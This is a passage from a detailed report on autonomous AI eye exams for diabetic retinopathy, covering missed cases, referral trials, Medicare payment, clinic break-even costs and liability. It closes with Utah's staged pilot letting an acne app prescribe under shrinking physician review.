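At a clinic where 10 percent of patients have the disease, a positive result raises a patient's chance of having it from 10 percent to about 50 percent. The patient should hear both numbers. Patients may worry for weeks over a false alarm if they take the result as a final diagnosis, or may skip the follow-up appointment if they hear that it is probably nothing.

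Where 10 percent of patients have the disease, about one in 65 of those with a negative result still has it. Where 24 percent have it, the risk after a negative result is about one in 23. Clinics where the disease is more common can trust a positive result more but should be more careful with a negative one.

In either case, clinics should not tell patients that their eyes are fine. Patients with a negative result should hear that the software misses about one in eight people with more-than-mild damage, and that new blurring or floaters are a reason to call before the next exam is due.

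### The missed patient's next exam

The 13 patients whose disease the software misses go home with the same instruction as the 816 it correctly clears. If 60 percent of them return a year later, in line with the national rate for yearly eye exams, and the software is as sensitive as before, it would find disease in about seven of the 13. The other six would remain undiagnosed.

The real number could be higher because the two exams are not independent. Damage outside the area the camera photographs will still be outside it next year. But damage that gets worse usually becomes easier to see. Researchers put the risk that untreated disease at this level will reach the proliferative stage within three years at 18.5 percent. At that rate, two or three of the 13 would reach it in that time if nobody found and treated them.

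*From guidelines to practice* says the American Diabetes Association accepts a two-year interval between exams for patients whose earlier exams were normal and whose blood sugar is well controlled. If a clinic counts one negative software result as a normal exam and moves the patient to a two-year interval, a patient whose disease the software missed waits two years instead of one for another chance at detection. *Cohort Profile*, which describes a large diabetes study in North East London, reports that in simulations, a blanket two-year interval delayed the diagnosis of 56.3 percent of sight-threatening cases. The delays disproportionately affected Black, South Asian and young patients.

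The London figures don't come from autonomous exams, but they are a good reason to keep to the 12-month interval in the software's instructions, apart from any liability for a missed case. A clinic also needs to phone patients who don't come back, because patients with missed disease are among them.

### Do same-day results bring more people to care?

The ACCESS trial tested this in 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at two Johns Hopkins pediatric diabetes sites in Baltimore (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*). The researchers randomly assigned 81 patients to an IDx-DR exam on the spot, without eye drops. The other 83 got a referral to an eye care provider, a scripted explanation of why the exam matters and a handout on how to get one.

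All 81 patients in the AI group completed an exam. In the other group, 18 of the 82 patients in the analysis (22 percent) did so within six months. The 100 percent figure is largely due to the study's design, since the AI exam took place at the same visit where families agreed to join. But avoiding a second trip is also the AI exam's main practical advantage.

The software flagged 25 of the 81 young people in the AI group, and 16 of those 25 (64 percent) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22 percent in the referral group. But the flagged patients had just learned they might have a disease, while the referral group had been told only that a routine exam was due. Of everyone assigned to each group, 16 of 81 saw an eye care provider in the AI group and 18 of 82 in the referral group. The software changed which patients went but did not increase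 the number who did. None of the 18 in the referral group turned out to have diabetic eye disease.

Many of the 16 probably didn't have the disease either. No autonomous eye system was cleared for patients under 22, so a retina specialist reviewed all the photographs as a precaution. Judged against the specialist's reading, the software missed nobody with the disease but gave a correct negative result to only 78.9 percent of the healthy patients, so about 15 of the 25 positive results were false. If patients with true and false positives were equally likely to go, six or seven of the 16 had the disease.

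The trial's survey also suggests that patients do not always take in an immediate result. Of the 80 patients in the AI group who answered, 82.5 percent agreed that their eyes were healthy. Only 14 did not agree, so at least ten of the 25 patients with a positive result must have said their eyes were healthy, even though the coordinator had a script for explaining the finding.

#### Trials in Rwanda and Tanzania

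*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Rwanda that tested whether people are more likely to attend a referral if they hear about it sooner. Software identified 275 people who needed a referral, and the researchers randomly assigned them to hear immediately or three to five days later, after a human had graded the images. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5 percent attended, compared with 39.6 percent of the others. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it is the best estimate of the effect of speed alone, because the same software had flagged everyone in both groups.

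The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (October 2026) reports the results of a much larger trial. The trial included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania, where eye specialists are scarce. Half had AI-supported screening with an immediate result and face-to-face counseling. For the other half, a health worker at a nearby hospital assessed the images, and patients got their results and counseling by phone weeks later.

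LSHTM's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that, among patients with retinopathy serious enough for referral, 35.9 percent of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2 percent of the standard group. Those who went took an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group.

Some of that gap may come from patients who saw a specialist late rather than never. If the eight weeks ran from the screening visit, patients who waited weeks for a phone call had much less time to attend. The trial also changed both how quickly patients got the result and how they heard it. A US clinic whose human readers already report within a week would probably gain less. Even with the immediate result, almost two-thirds of the patients who needed a specialist had not seen one after eight weeks.

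#### US adults

Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies, including ACCESS and the Rwandan trial but not the Tanzanian one. Patients in the AI pathways were 1.89 times as likely to complete a referral, a difference of about 24 percentage points, or about one more completed visit for every four patients referred. The review says "screened," but the figure applies to patients referred. The reviewers rate the certainty as low because results varied widely. The gain was 37 to 42 points in studies where clinics had previously referred every patient with diabetes, and 12 to 24 points in studies where people already read the photographs.

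Two of the six studies followed US adults. In one, 55.4 percent of the patients referred after an EyeArt exam attended within a year, compared with 18.7 percent of earlier patients who had a routine referral. Staff also phoned the EyeArt patients within two weeks to book the visit, so the difference can't be attributed to the software alone. In the other, at Stanford, attendance at the university's own eye institute within 90 days was 35.5 percent with the AI workflow and 12.0 percent with human grading. The researchers compared successive periods, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

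A prompt phone call may achieve much of the same effect without autonomous software. In *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*, Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues (2026) studied a program at 75 Pennsylvania primary care clinics in which ophthalmologists read the photographs. Of 3,121 exams that called for follow-up, only 32.3 percent led to a recorded eye visit within six months. Patients whom staff contacted on the same or the next day had 63 percent lower odds of dropping out than those contacted after two months or never. But staff may have found it easier to reach the patients who were more likely to attend anyway.

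The sickest patients in Pennsylvania were only somewhat more likely to have a recorded follow-up eye visit. Of 82 exams that showed proliferative retinopathy, 47 had no recorded eye visit in the next six months, although some patients may have seen outside doctors whose reports never reached the record. Patients who often missed other medical appointments were also more likely to miss the eye visit. Clinics already have that history on file and could use it to decide whom to call first.

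### What the Johns Hopkins analysis can show

In an analysis published in April 2026, Johns Hopkins Medicine looked at 3,745 adults with diabetes who came to its Wilmer Eye Institute for a retinopathy evaluation between August 2020 and September 2022. Primary care clinicians had referred 3,352 of them, and the AI software had prompted the other 393 referrals. Black patients made up 64.9 percent of the AI group and 44.4 percent of the clinician-referred group.

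The researchers used statistical matching to account for other differences between the groups, and patients who came through the AI route were still 15 percent more likely to be Black. The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* presents this as evidence that the software makes patients more likely to see a specialist. But the sample included only patients who came to the eye institute, so nobody can calculate an attendance rate for either route without knowing how many patients were referred and didn't come.

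The difference has other possible explanations. In 2019, Black patients made up 47 percent of diabetes patients at the Johns Hopkins primary care sites that later got the software and 38 percent at the others, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*. Retinopathy is also more common among Black patients, so more of them would test positive and get a referral. The study's leader, T.Y. Alvin Liu, believes an immediate result convinces patients that they need care. His explanation is consistent with the Rwandan trial, but an observational study of people who attended can't separate it from the others.

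The data on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, are even less informative. The researchers found no difference in attendance by Medicaid coverage, but only 0.8 percent of the AI group, or about three people, had it.

The earlier Johns Hopkins study, which found a larger rise in yearly testing at the AI sites, counted every diabetes patient in the system, so its results include the share who were tested. Even after the rise, only 54.5 percent of patients at the AI sites got a test in 2021. The researchers did not track whether patients who tested positive saw a specialist, but they named this as a task for later work.

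### Treatment and eyesight

An exam can only save sight through a chain of later events, and the comparative evidence covers the first two links.

| Outcome | Measured against a comparison group? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exam completed | Yes | 100% versus 22% in ACCESS |
| Specialist seen | Yes | 35.9% versus 18.2% of patients needing referral in Tanzania |
| Treatment given | Not in these trials | Small patient counts and computer models |
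| Sight saved | Not in these trials | Computer models |

Few studies follow patients as far as treatment. One that did, *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa*, used AI alongside conventional screening and referred 79 people to an ophthalmologist, but the researchers could find out what happened to only 25. Seven of the 25 had retinopathy, of whom two received injections and one had laser treatment. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have been treated anyway.

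Eyesight is harder to study because diabetes takes years to damage it. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Screening for Patients With Diabetic Retinopathy and Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, the protocol for a new randomized trial, calls measuring blindness impractical because companies update their software so often that the tested version would be out of date by the time the results came in. The researchers will model blindness instead.

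Channa, Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes*, built such a model for US adults. It estimates how many of every 100,000 people with diabetes would lose vision within five years:

- 1,637 with no screening
- 1,625 with exams by eye care providers
- 1,535 with autonomous AI exams
- 1,167 with autonomous AI exams, if every patient also followed the recommended treatment

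In the model, the AI exam prevents one more case of vision loss than the conventional exam for about every 1,100 people with diabetes, or 27,000 cases among 30 million Americans. Most of the advantage comes from the assumptions that 95 percent of patients accept the AI exam but only 20 percent accept the conventional one, and that 75 percent see a specialist after a positive AI result, compared with 29 percent after a positive result from an eye care provider.

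Some of these assumptions seem to favor the software. About 40 percent of patients at the Johns Hopkins sites without the software got a yearly test, and follow-up after a positive AI result was 64 percent in ACCESS and lower in Tanzania. When Channa and colleagues varied one assumption at a time, the AI exam still did better unless follow-up after its positive results fell to 8 percent or eye treatment was much less effective than they assumed. The finding that the AI exam does better is therefore more believable than the estimate of how much better it does.

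A newer model in *Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams* (Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann, 2026) estimates that AI strategies would lead 7.5 to 8 times as many patients to start treatment as screening by eye professionals. No trial has observed a difference nearly that large. Michael Abràmoff, a director of and investor in Digital Diagnostics, co-authored ACCESS, both Johns Hopkins studies and both models.

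### Diagnoses without specialists

The Johns Hopkins researchers themselves raise the most serious objection. They write, in a passage The Ophthalmologist quotes, that even perfect screening will not improve outcomes across the population unless patients can get to an ophthalmologist for evaluation and treatment. A patient who learns of a possible eye disease but can't get an appointment is left with a worry and a note in the chart, but no treatment. Patients with false positive results need the same appointments, which may delay care for someone who needs treatment.

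One reply is that the exam helps specialists spend their time on patients who need them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and patients attend at the rates found in ACCESS. If the clinic refers everyone for a routine exam and 22 percent go, specialists see 220 people, about 22 of them with the disease. If the software reads everyone's photographs and 64 percent of the 171 patients who test positive go, specialists see about half as many people (109) but two and a half times as many with the disease (56).

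The saving in visits depends on good photographs. At Boston's success rate, the same 1,000 patients would produce 123 positive and 280 ungradable results. If 64 percent of those 403 patients went, specialists would see about 258 people, about 58 of them with the disease. A clinic with poor photographs can still find more disease than it would under routine referral, but it will need more specialist time.

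It also helps that a primary care clinician can respond to a positive result without a specialist, by working harder to control the patient's blood sugar and blood pressure. But most of the potential benefit still depends on eye doctors. In Channa and colleagues' model, perfect adherence to diabetes treatment prevents 110 more cases of vision loss per 100,000 people, compared with 294 for eye treatment.

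The UK's experience supports both sides. The country began national screening in 2003, and by 2010 retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, as *Save our Sight (SOS)* reports. But England's program also has referral arrangements and national standards. *Diabetic Eye Screening Attendance Among Minority Ethnic and Other Inequality-Affected Populations* credits the decline in sight loss to better diabetes care and treatment as well as screening. The lesson for a US clinic is to secure specialist appointments before it starts testing, as the New Hampshire pilot is trying to do with volunteers.

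If appointments remain scarce, staff have to decide which patients to see first. EyeArt's separate result for vision-threatening disease gives them a basis for deciding, but a positive result from LumineticsCore or AEYE-DS does not. A clinic that uses either of these two systems and has a long waiting list should ask an eye specialist to look at the photographs of everyone who tests positive, so that the most urgent patients don't wait behind patients with false positives.

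## Getting paid and settling who is liable

A clinic bills for the autonomous eye exam under CPT 92229, which pays even though no physician reads the photographs. The code covers photographs of one or both eyes, the analysis and a report, according to AAPC's *CPT® 92229, Under Ophthalmoscopy Procedures*. Optos' *2026 Retinal Imaging CPT Codes and Rates* lists Medicare's national rates for this code and for the two older codes for remote reading by people.

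| Code | Who reads the images | Medicare rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 92227 | Staff | $18.70 |
| 92228 | A physician | $30.39 |
| 92229 | Software | $46.76 |

Medicare therefore pays about 50% more for the software's reading than for a physician's. Each rate covers both eyes. The billing rules also favor the software in primary care. Clinics generally can't bill either of the older codes on the same day as an ordinary office visit, but Optos lists no such conflict for 92229. A clinic that uses the software to examine a patient's eyes during a diabetes appointment can usually collect payment for both the exam and the visit.

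Billing staff still find these codes confusing. The American Medical Association kept receiving questions, including about modifiers, the suffixes that show an insurer how a service differed from the usual one, so it published a new clarification in May 2026 (CPT Assistant, *Coding Clarification*, 2026).

### How Medicare set the price

Medicare normally builds a rate from the physician's work and the clinic's expenses, such as staff time, supplies and equipment. This exam involves no physician work, and its main expense is software, which the formula doesn't count well. In 2021 Medicare let its regional contractors set the price. Several of them chose $54.51, but the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio paid less, as the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code* reported.

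For 2022, Medicare set a national price by borrowing the value of code 92325, which covers modifying a contact lens, because it judged that the two services use similar resources. That gave a payment of about $45 to $46, according to Bruce Document Blog (2026). The price does not measure what the software costs or how much sight it saves, so the gap between $46.76 for the software's reading and $30.39 for a physician's does not show which reading is better.

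Private insurers negotiate their own rates. PayerPrice's *Rate Benchmarking* reports national averages of $51.74 to $101.56 for four large insurers, and a median of $36.99 for Medicaid in eight states. A clinic's income from the same exam can therefore vary almost threefold depending on the patient's insurance.

Federally qualified health centers serve many of the patients who miss eye exams. Medicare pays these centers a set amount per visit, roughly $208 in 2026, and billing code 92229 adds nothing to it. If the patient was coming in anyway, the center does the exam for no extra money. State Medicaid programs have their own rules, so a center would have to check with its state before budgeting for any income from the exam.

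### The quality measure

Insurers have another reason to pay for autonomous exams, which count toward their quality scores. As part of the Healthcare Effectiveness Data and Information Set (HEDIS), US health plans report the share of their members with diabetes, aged 18 to 75, who get a retinal exam. An insurer can count an autonomous exam from a claim for 92229 alone. Plans often pass part of the reward for good scores on to clinics as bonuses. AEYE Health uses the HEDIS measure as a selling point, along with a similar eye exam measure in Medicare's quality program for clinicians.

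The HEDIS measure counts only the exam, so a patient who tests positive and never sees a specialist is a success. It can also count a negative exam from the previous year. If a plan applies this rule to software results, it could meet its target even when a patient skips the yearly exam specified in the software's instructions. The measure also includes patients aged 18 to 21, which gives clinics trying to raise their scores a reason to photograph them even though LumineticsCore is indicated only from age 22.

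### Why a fee per use fits software poorly

A human reader costs about the same for each exam, whereas most of the cost of software comes before the first exam, in development, trials and FDA filings. Each additional reading then costs the company almost nothing. If a clinic pays $10,000 a year for a subscription, the software costs it $100 per exam at 100 exams a year and $10 at 1,000. Medicare pays $46.76 per exam in both cases, which is far too little to cover the subscription at the lower volume and well above its cost at the higher one.

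A fee per use also rewards volume, whether or not the extra exams help anyone. Paying clinics a flat amount for having the software would remove that incentive and solve the small clinic's problem, but it would also pay clinics that leave their cameras unused. The Boston and Goldstein figures on idle cameras suggest that this matters.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has been asking for advice on how to pay for AI since July 2025, when it acknowledged that AI did not fit its categories of labor, supplies and equipment (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026). Setting payment is harder because some companies charge by subscription and others by the click. CMS has said some of these arrangements raise program integrity concerns, meaning a risk of fraud or abuse (Auble, 2026, *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*).

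### Medicare's rules for 2027

In July 2026 CMS proposed a Medicare payment category called Software as a Medical Service. It is meant for clinical programs that turn a patient's data into a diagnosis, a risk score or treatment advice, according to Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*. The name fits the eye exam well, but the proposal mostly concerned hospital outpatient departments, which Medicare pays under a separate system.

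There, CMS proposed to put 36 billing codes in the category. It would move 21 of them into "New Technology" payment groups, which are for services with little billing history, and keep their rates close to 2026 levels. A new label, O1, would let the agency track the claims while it worked on a permanent method. Auble does not list the codes, so a hospital-owned clinic has to check the rule's tables for 92229.

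The proposal for physicians' offices was much narrower. It covered about ten laboratory codes and would leave their prices to the regional contractors, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS Releases Physician Fee Schedule Rule* (2026). McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways* also describes it as a change for laboratory services. A primary care office that bills 92229 would have seen no difference. In the same document, CMS asked whether Medicare should keep relying on the American Medical Association's codes at all, which could eventually matter more to the exam than the new category.

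CMS released both final rules on November 4, 2026, but it is still unclear whether the hospital category survived as proposed. National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* (2026) covers surgery, imaging and drug payments among the main changes. The best sign that CMS went ahead in some form is an announcement from Vektor Medical (2026), which sells heart-mapping software. The company said the final rule had put its service in a New Technology group, with separate payment starting in January. But CMS could have done this for one product without adopting the whole category, and the company's release doesn't mention the category.

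The final physician fee schedule has a more certain effect, lowering rates by an average of 2.31 percent for most physicians, mainly because a temporary increase from Congress expires (KFF, *Medicare Physician Payments*, 2026). If the relative value of 92229 stays the same, its payment drops from $46.76 to about $45.68, though Congress could still restore the increase.

CMS will also cut payment by 20 percent for the cheaper service when an office visit and a minor procedure fall on the same day. The cut probably doesn't apply to the retinal exam, which is a diagnostic test, but a clinic can check its first claims in January to be sure. From April 2027, approved accountable care organizations (groups of providers that share in any savings they make for Medicare) may waive many patients' share of the bill. That share is normally 20 percent, or about $9 for this exam.

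### How many exams a clinic needs

A clinic covers its costs when:

**Exams needed per year = fixed annual cost ÷ (payment − license fee − staff cost per exam)**

The payments below come from Optos and PayerPrice. Vendors rarely publish their prices, so the costs are assumptions that a clinic should replace with its own quotes:

- **Fixed cost:** $6,000 a year, made up of $4,000 for a $20,000 camera that lasts five years and $2,000 for maintenance, training and the link to the record system.
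- **License fee:** $25 per exam.
- **Staff cost:** $7 per exam, for 15 minutes at $28 an hour including benefits. Assistants in Nebraska finish the exam itself in six minutes, but someone also has to check eligibility and arrange referrals.

At Medicare's 2026 rate, each exam leaves $46.76 − $25 − $7 = $14.76, and $6,000 ÷ $14.76 comes to 407 exams a year.

| If every patient had this coverage | Payment | Left after license and staff | Exams needed per year |
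|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid, median of eight states | $36.99 | $4.99 | 1,203 |
| Medicare, 2027 (estimate) | $45.68 | $13.68 | 439 |
| Medicare, 2026 | $46.76 | $14.76 | 407 |
| Private, lowest of four averages | $51.74 | $19.74 | 304 |
| Private, highest of four averages | $101.56 | $69.56 | 87 |

Because the margin is thin, small changes in payment have large effects. Medicare's 2.3 percent cut raises the number of exams needed to break even by 8 percent. A health center that gets no separate fee loses $32 on each exam, so no number of exams will cover the cost. It depends on bonuses, grants or donations. The free software in the Delaware pilot would remove the license fee, lowering the break-even point at Medicare's rate from 407 exams to 151.

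The next table compares a small rural clinic with a large one, both paid $46.76 per exam. It also shows what happens if the vendor charges $10,000 a year instead of the $25 fee.

| | Small rural clinic, 100 exams a year | Large clinic, 1,000 exams a year |
|---|---|---|
| $25 license fee per exam | Loses $4,524 | Gains $8,760 |
| $10,000 annual subscription | Loses $12,024 | Gains $23,760 |

The two contracts break even at almost the same volume, 407 and 403 exams, but the small clinic loses much more under the subscription. A small clinic should therefore prefer to pay per exam, and a large one should ask for a subscription. To break even on 100 exams under the per-exam contract, the small clinic would need a payment of $92 per exam, and only one of the four private averages is that high. An insurer's bonus of about $45 per completed exam would also close the gap, as would sharing a camera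 with neighboring practices if that cut the fixed cost enough.

Rural clinics can break even. The MaineHealth practice that does up to 10 exams a week would pass the break-even point of 407 a year if it sustained that pace. The Boston clinics, which averaged about 200 exams each over periods of up to three years, would fall well short. A large hospital system can absorb the loss and may earn some of it back by treating the referred patients in its own eye department. An independent rural clinic refers them to other providers, who earn that income instead.

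All these figures assume the clinic gets paid for every exam. The billing code includes an analysis and a report, so an insurer may refuse to pay when the software can't grade the photographs. At Boston's 72 percent success rate, the average Medicare payment per attempt would fall to about $33.67. To break even, the clinic would then need about 3,600 exams a year if the vendor still charged $25 for failed attempts, or 693 if it charged only for successful ones. Whether the contract charges for failed attempts is therefore especially important to a clinic whose staff are still learning to use the camera.

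### Who could be sued over a missed case

Suppose the software reports no disease, and two years later a specialist finds advanced retinopathy and permanent loss of sight. The patient could sue the developer, the clinic and the clinician who ordered the exam, each on different grounds.

The natural claim against the developer is product liability, arguing that the design was defective or the warnings were inadequate. Federal law blocks most such claims against devices that went through the FDA's full approval process, as the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The eye systems took easier routes through the FDA. Claims over products cleared through the 510(k) process can generally go ahead under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), but the law is less settled for De Novo devices such as the original IDx-DR.

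Proving a defect is harder. The developer has disclosed that the software misses about one in eight patients with the disease, so a single miss can happen even when the product works as promised. The patient would have to show, for example, that an update had made the software worse, or that the company knew it performed badly on patients like them.

The claim against the clinician is malpractice, which depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. A family doctor who can't grade a retina has a good defense for relying on an FDA-authorized test. That defense fails if the doctor had reason to doubt the result, such as a patient's complaint of new floaters. The clinic is liable for its staff's mistakes and for failures in its own systems, including training and follow-up. At most federally funded health centers, the patient would bring the malpractice claim against the US government,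 which covers the centers and their employees under the Federal Tort Claims Act.

Whoever the defendant is, the patient must also show that an earlier diagnosis would have saved their sight. The stored photographs make this easier to prove than in many malpractice cases, because an expert can read them again. But an expert who knows that the patient lost vision is more likely to see damage in an old photograph.

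It is therefore possible that the software was wrong, nobody was legally at fault, and the patient gets nothing.

### What a developer's promise covers

A 2019 American Medical Association policy holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis, and that they must accept it, through malpractice insurance and in their agreements with users. The reasoning is that liability should fall on whoever knows the risks and can reduce them, and a primary care doctor can't inspect the algorithm, retrain it or check its answer. The policy also serves the interests of the doctors the association represents, and it doesn't bind any court.

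Digital Diagnostics takes the same position. It accepts liability by contract for its system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. Abràmoff, its founder, has argued that clinicians should not be liable for a decision they were not qualified to make themselves. Accepting liability also helps the company sell its system, since fear of lawsuits would otherwise put off many clinics.

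This agreement, however, applies only when the clinic uses the product properly and within its indication. Because it is with the clinic, it may give the patient no direct right to payment. If the company agrees only to cover the clinic's losses, the patient still has to win a case against somebody first. The company also has to be solvent when the claim arrives, which may be years after the exam.

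| What went wrong | Who probably answers for it |
|---|---|
| Good photographs of an eligible patient, but the software missed the disease | The developer, under its promise |
| Poor photographs that the software accepted as good enough | Open to dispute |
| The patient was 19, had known retinopathy, or the clinic used an unlisted camera | The clinic |
| The patient reported blurred vision, but the clinician relied on a negative result | The clinician and the clinic |
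| The software could not grade the images, and nobody arranged another exam | The clinic |
| The result was positive, but nobody made the referral | The clinic |
| A specialist reviewed the images later and also missed the disease | The specialist, possibly along with the developer |

Poor photographs are likely to cause the most disputes over liability. The developer can blame the operator, but the clinic can answer that it relied on the product's built-in quality check to reject bad pictures. A clinic should ask for a contract that settles this in advance. It should also keep the photographs and a record of who took them and which software version was used, because without these it can't show that the software was at fault.

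The last row shows a drawback of human oversight. Later specialist reviews like UI Health's should catch some of the missed cases, but they also mean that a human reviewer can be blamed for missing one, and they may give the developer grounds to argue that its result was not final.

### No ruling yet

No US court appears to have decided who is liable when an autonomous eye exam misses a case, and no settlement over a missed case has become public. One likely reason is that few of these exams have been done. The disease also progresses slowly, and many patients who lose sight may never learn that an earlier result was wrong.

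The closest guidance comes from a case about a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's death. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, which courts had often been reluctant to do with software. The ruling came from a trial court early in the case, and other judges need not follow it, but a patient suing the maker of an AI eye exam would cite it.

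Two Senate bills from 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from civil suits over errors when a licensed professional uses their AI to serve a client, if the developers publish certain information about how it works and where it fails. A licensed clinician orders every autonomous eye exam, so the RISE Act could shield the developer and leave the patient to sue a clinician who had no way to check the result.

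## Letting AI diagnose and prescribe under Utah's staged pilots

Nolla Health's acne app in Utah diagnoses patients and chooses their treatment, whereas a clinician who orders an autonomous eye exam still decides what to do about the result. If the app does well at first, it will send prescriptions to pharmacies before any doctor has seen them. Utah allows this through a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that temporarily suspends specific state rules for one company's AI product. The contract also specifies how closely physicians must check the AI's decisions at each stage.

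### What a Utah agreement does

The company, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and the agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, all sign the agreement. The AI office cannot grant relief without that agency, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state's Medical Licensing Board advises the division but does not sign.

Doctronic's contract for its refill chatbot is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was signed in October 2025 despite its title. In it, the division promises to take no action over unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI authorizes a renewal, and sets aside parts of the telehealth rules. Holland & Knight reports that Nolla has similar relief under the state's pharmacy, medical and osteopathic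 practice laws.

Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires a company to obey every rule that its agreement does not expressly waive or modify, so privacy, consumer protection and malpractice law still apply. The state does not endorse the product or accept responsibility for any losses.

A company first submits a short proposal and then a longer one, typically 20 to 50 pages. The AI office reviews the longer proposal before sending it to outside clinical, technical and public health experts. It also asks for a working demonstration that its staff can try to break, along with the company's patient terms, privacy policy and insurance documents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. A working group from the licensing board now also gives feedback, and new proposals will go to third-party evaluators.

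The office does not require a satisfactory answer to every question in its scoring guide. It generally accepts a firm commitment to add a safeguard later, and it will consider an explanation of why one isn't feasible. That is reasonable while physicians approve every case, but the office would need to confirm that the company has kept its commitments before letting physicians stop doing so.

An agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The office can also end an agreement at any time for any reason. The suspended rules then apply to the company again. Only the legislature or an agency's formal rulemaking can change those rules permanently.

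### From a face scan to a prescription

Nolla's pilot opened to patients on October 5, 2026, about two weeks after the parties signed the agreement, which The Gold Report's *Meet Your New AI Doctor* (2026) dates to September 22. It is for Utah adults with mild to moderate acne, and the app costs $4.99 a month. A patient goes through these steps:

1. **Intake.** The patient answers questions about their medical history for 10 to 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*.
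2. **Face scan.** The patient photographs their face from five angles.
3. **Severity score.** The software rates how oily the skin is and scores the acne from clear to severe.
4. **Hard stops.** The app checks for conditions that must make it refuse or hand the case to a physician. These include being under 18, pregnancy, breastfeeding, organ impairment and severe acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds a weakened immune system.
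5. **Choice of drug.** The app picks from eight medicines that patients apply to the skin, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports. They include tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The app may not order any oral drug, including isotretinoin, the powerful acne pill once sold as Accutane.
6. **Prescription.** The order goes to a pharmacy, with a label showing that AI initiated it.
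7. **Follow-up.** The patient checks in weekly, and the app refers anyone who isn't improving to a clinician, Nolla's medical adviser Zaid Fadul told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

The hard stop for severe acne applies above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, which dermatologists usually score in whole numbers from 0 for clear skin to 4 for severe acne. The app produces this score itself, so if it underrates a severe case, the hard stop would not trigger. A physician reviewing the photographs could notice that mistake. But if a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, both the app and a physician reviewing the same answers would miss it.

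The drugs are fairly safe. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, lists redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects. A wrong diagnosis may be the bigger risk. Rosacea, for instance, can look like acne, and tretinoin may irritate it. The weekly check-ins should catch some misdiagnoses, but only after the patient has started using the wrong cream.

Before the pilot, Nolla launched remote acne care in more than 40 states, with clinicians reviewing its treatment plans without meeting the patient, according to Nolla Health (2025). The company said it had cut clinicians' time per patient tenfold in Norway. The pilot therefore removes what may already have been a brief remote check. HealthDay compares the $5 app with a $150 to $300 dermatologist visit, but much of that saving probably comes from remote care and would remain if a doctor still approved each prescription.

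### How physician review shrinks

Nolla starts with prospective review, in which physicians check decisions before they take effect. It then moves to retrospective review, in which physicians check decisions afterwards, at first in every case and later in a sample.

| Stage | When the prescription goes out | Who checks it | Patients, according to HealthDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After physicians approve it | Two independent Utah-licensed physicians review every case | First 100 |
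| 2 | Before any physician has to see it | Physicians review every case afterwards, each week | Next 400 |
| 3 | Before any physician has to see it | Physicians review at least 10 percent of cases each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement | From the 501st |

News reports disagree on the patient numbers. Fadul told KSL that the second stage would cover about 500 patients, while NDTV Profit counts prescriptions instead. The state's FAQ gives no patient count for Nolla, only a requirement that a pilot have a good record "across hundreds of cases" before it can leave the first stage. A hundred patients could produce hundreds of cases only if most needed several prescriptions. The signed agreement is the authoritative source for the number.

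To move to the pilot's next stage, Nolla must treat enough patients and reach at least 95 percent concordance, the share of cases in which reviewing physicians agree with the app. It must also miss no hard stops and get the state's approval. HealthDay reports that the two other companies that joined the program in October need this approval in writing.

Nolla says its system agreed with doctors in more than 96 percent of cases in internal tests, and Fadul says the company tested more than 10,000 cases in advance. If the app's true rate is 96 percent, it still has about a one in five chance of falling below the 95 percent pass mark in a run of 100 cases.

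As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Nolla had moved beyond the first stage, so two physicians presumably still approve every prescription. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. If a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure occurs in a later stage, Nolla must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

High concordance means that the app usually makes the decision a physician would make from the same photographs and answers, but it doesn't measure whether patients' skin cleared up. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told KSL that the company's monthly reports include any outcomes it has observed. Results from the weekly check-ins, including how many patients stopped answering, would be better evidence of how well the treatment works.

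### When the FAQ promises a review first

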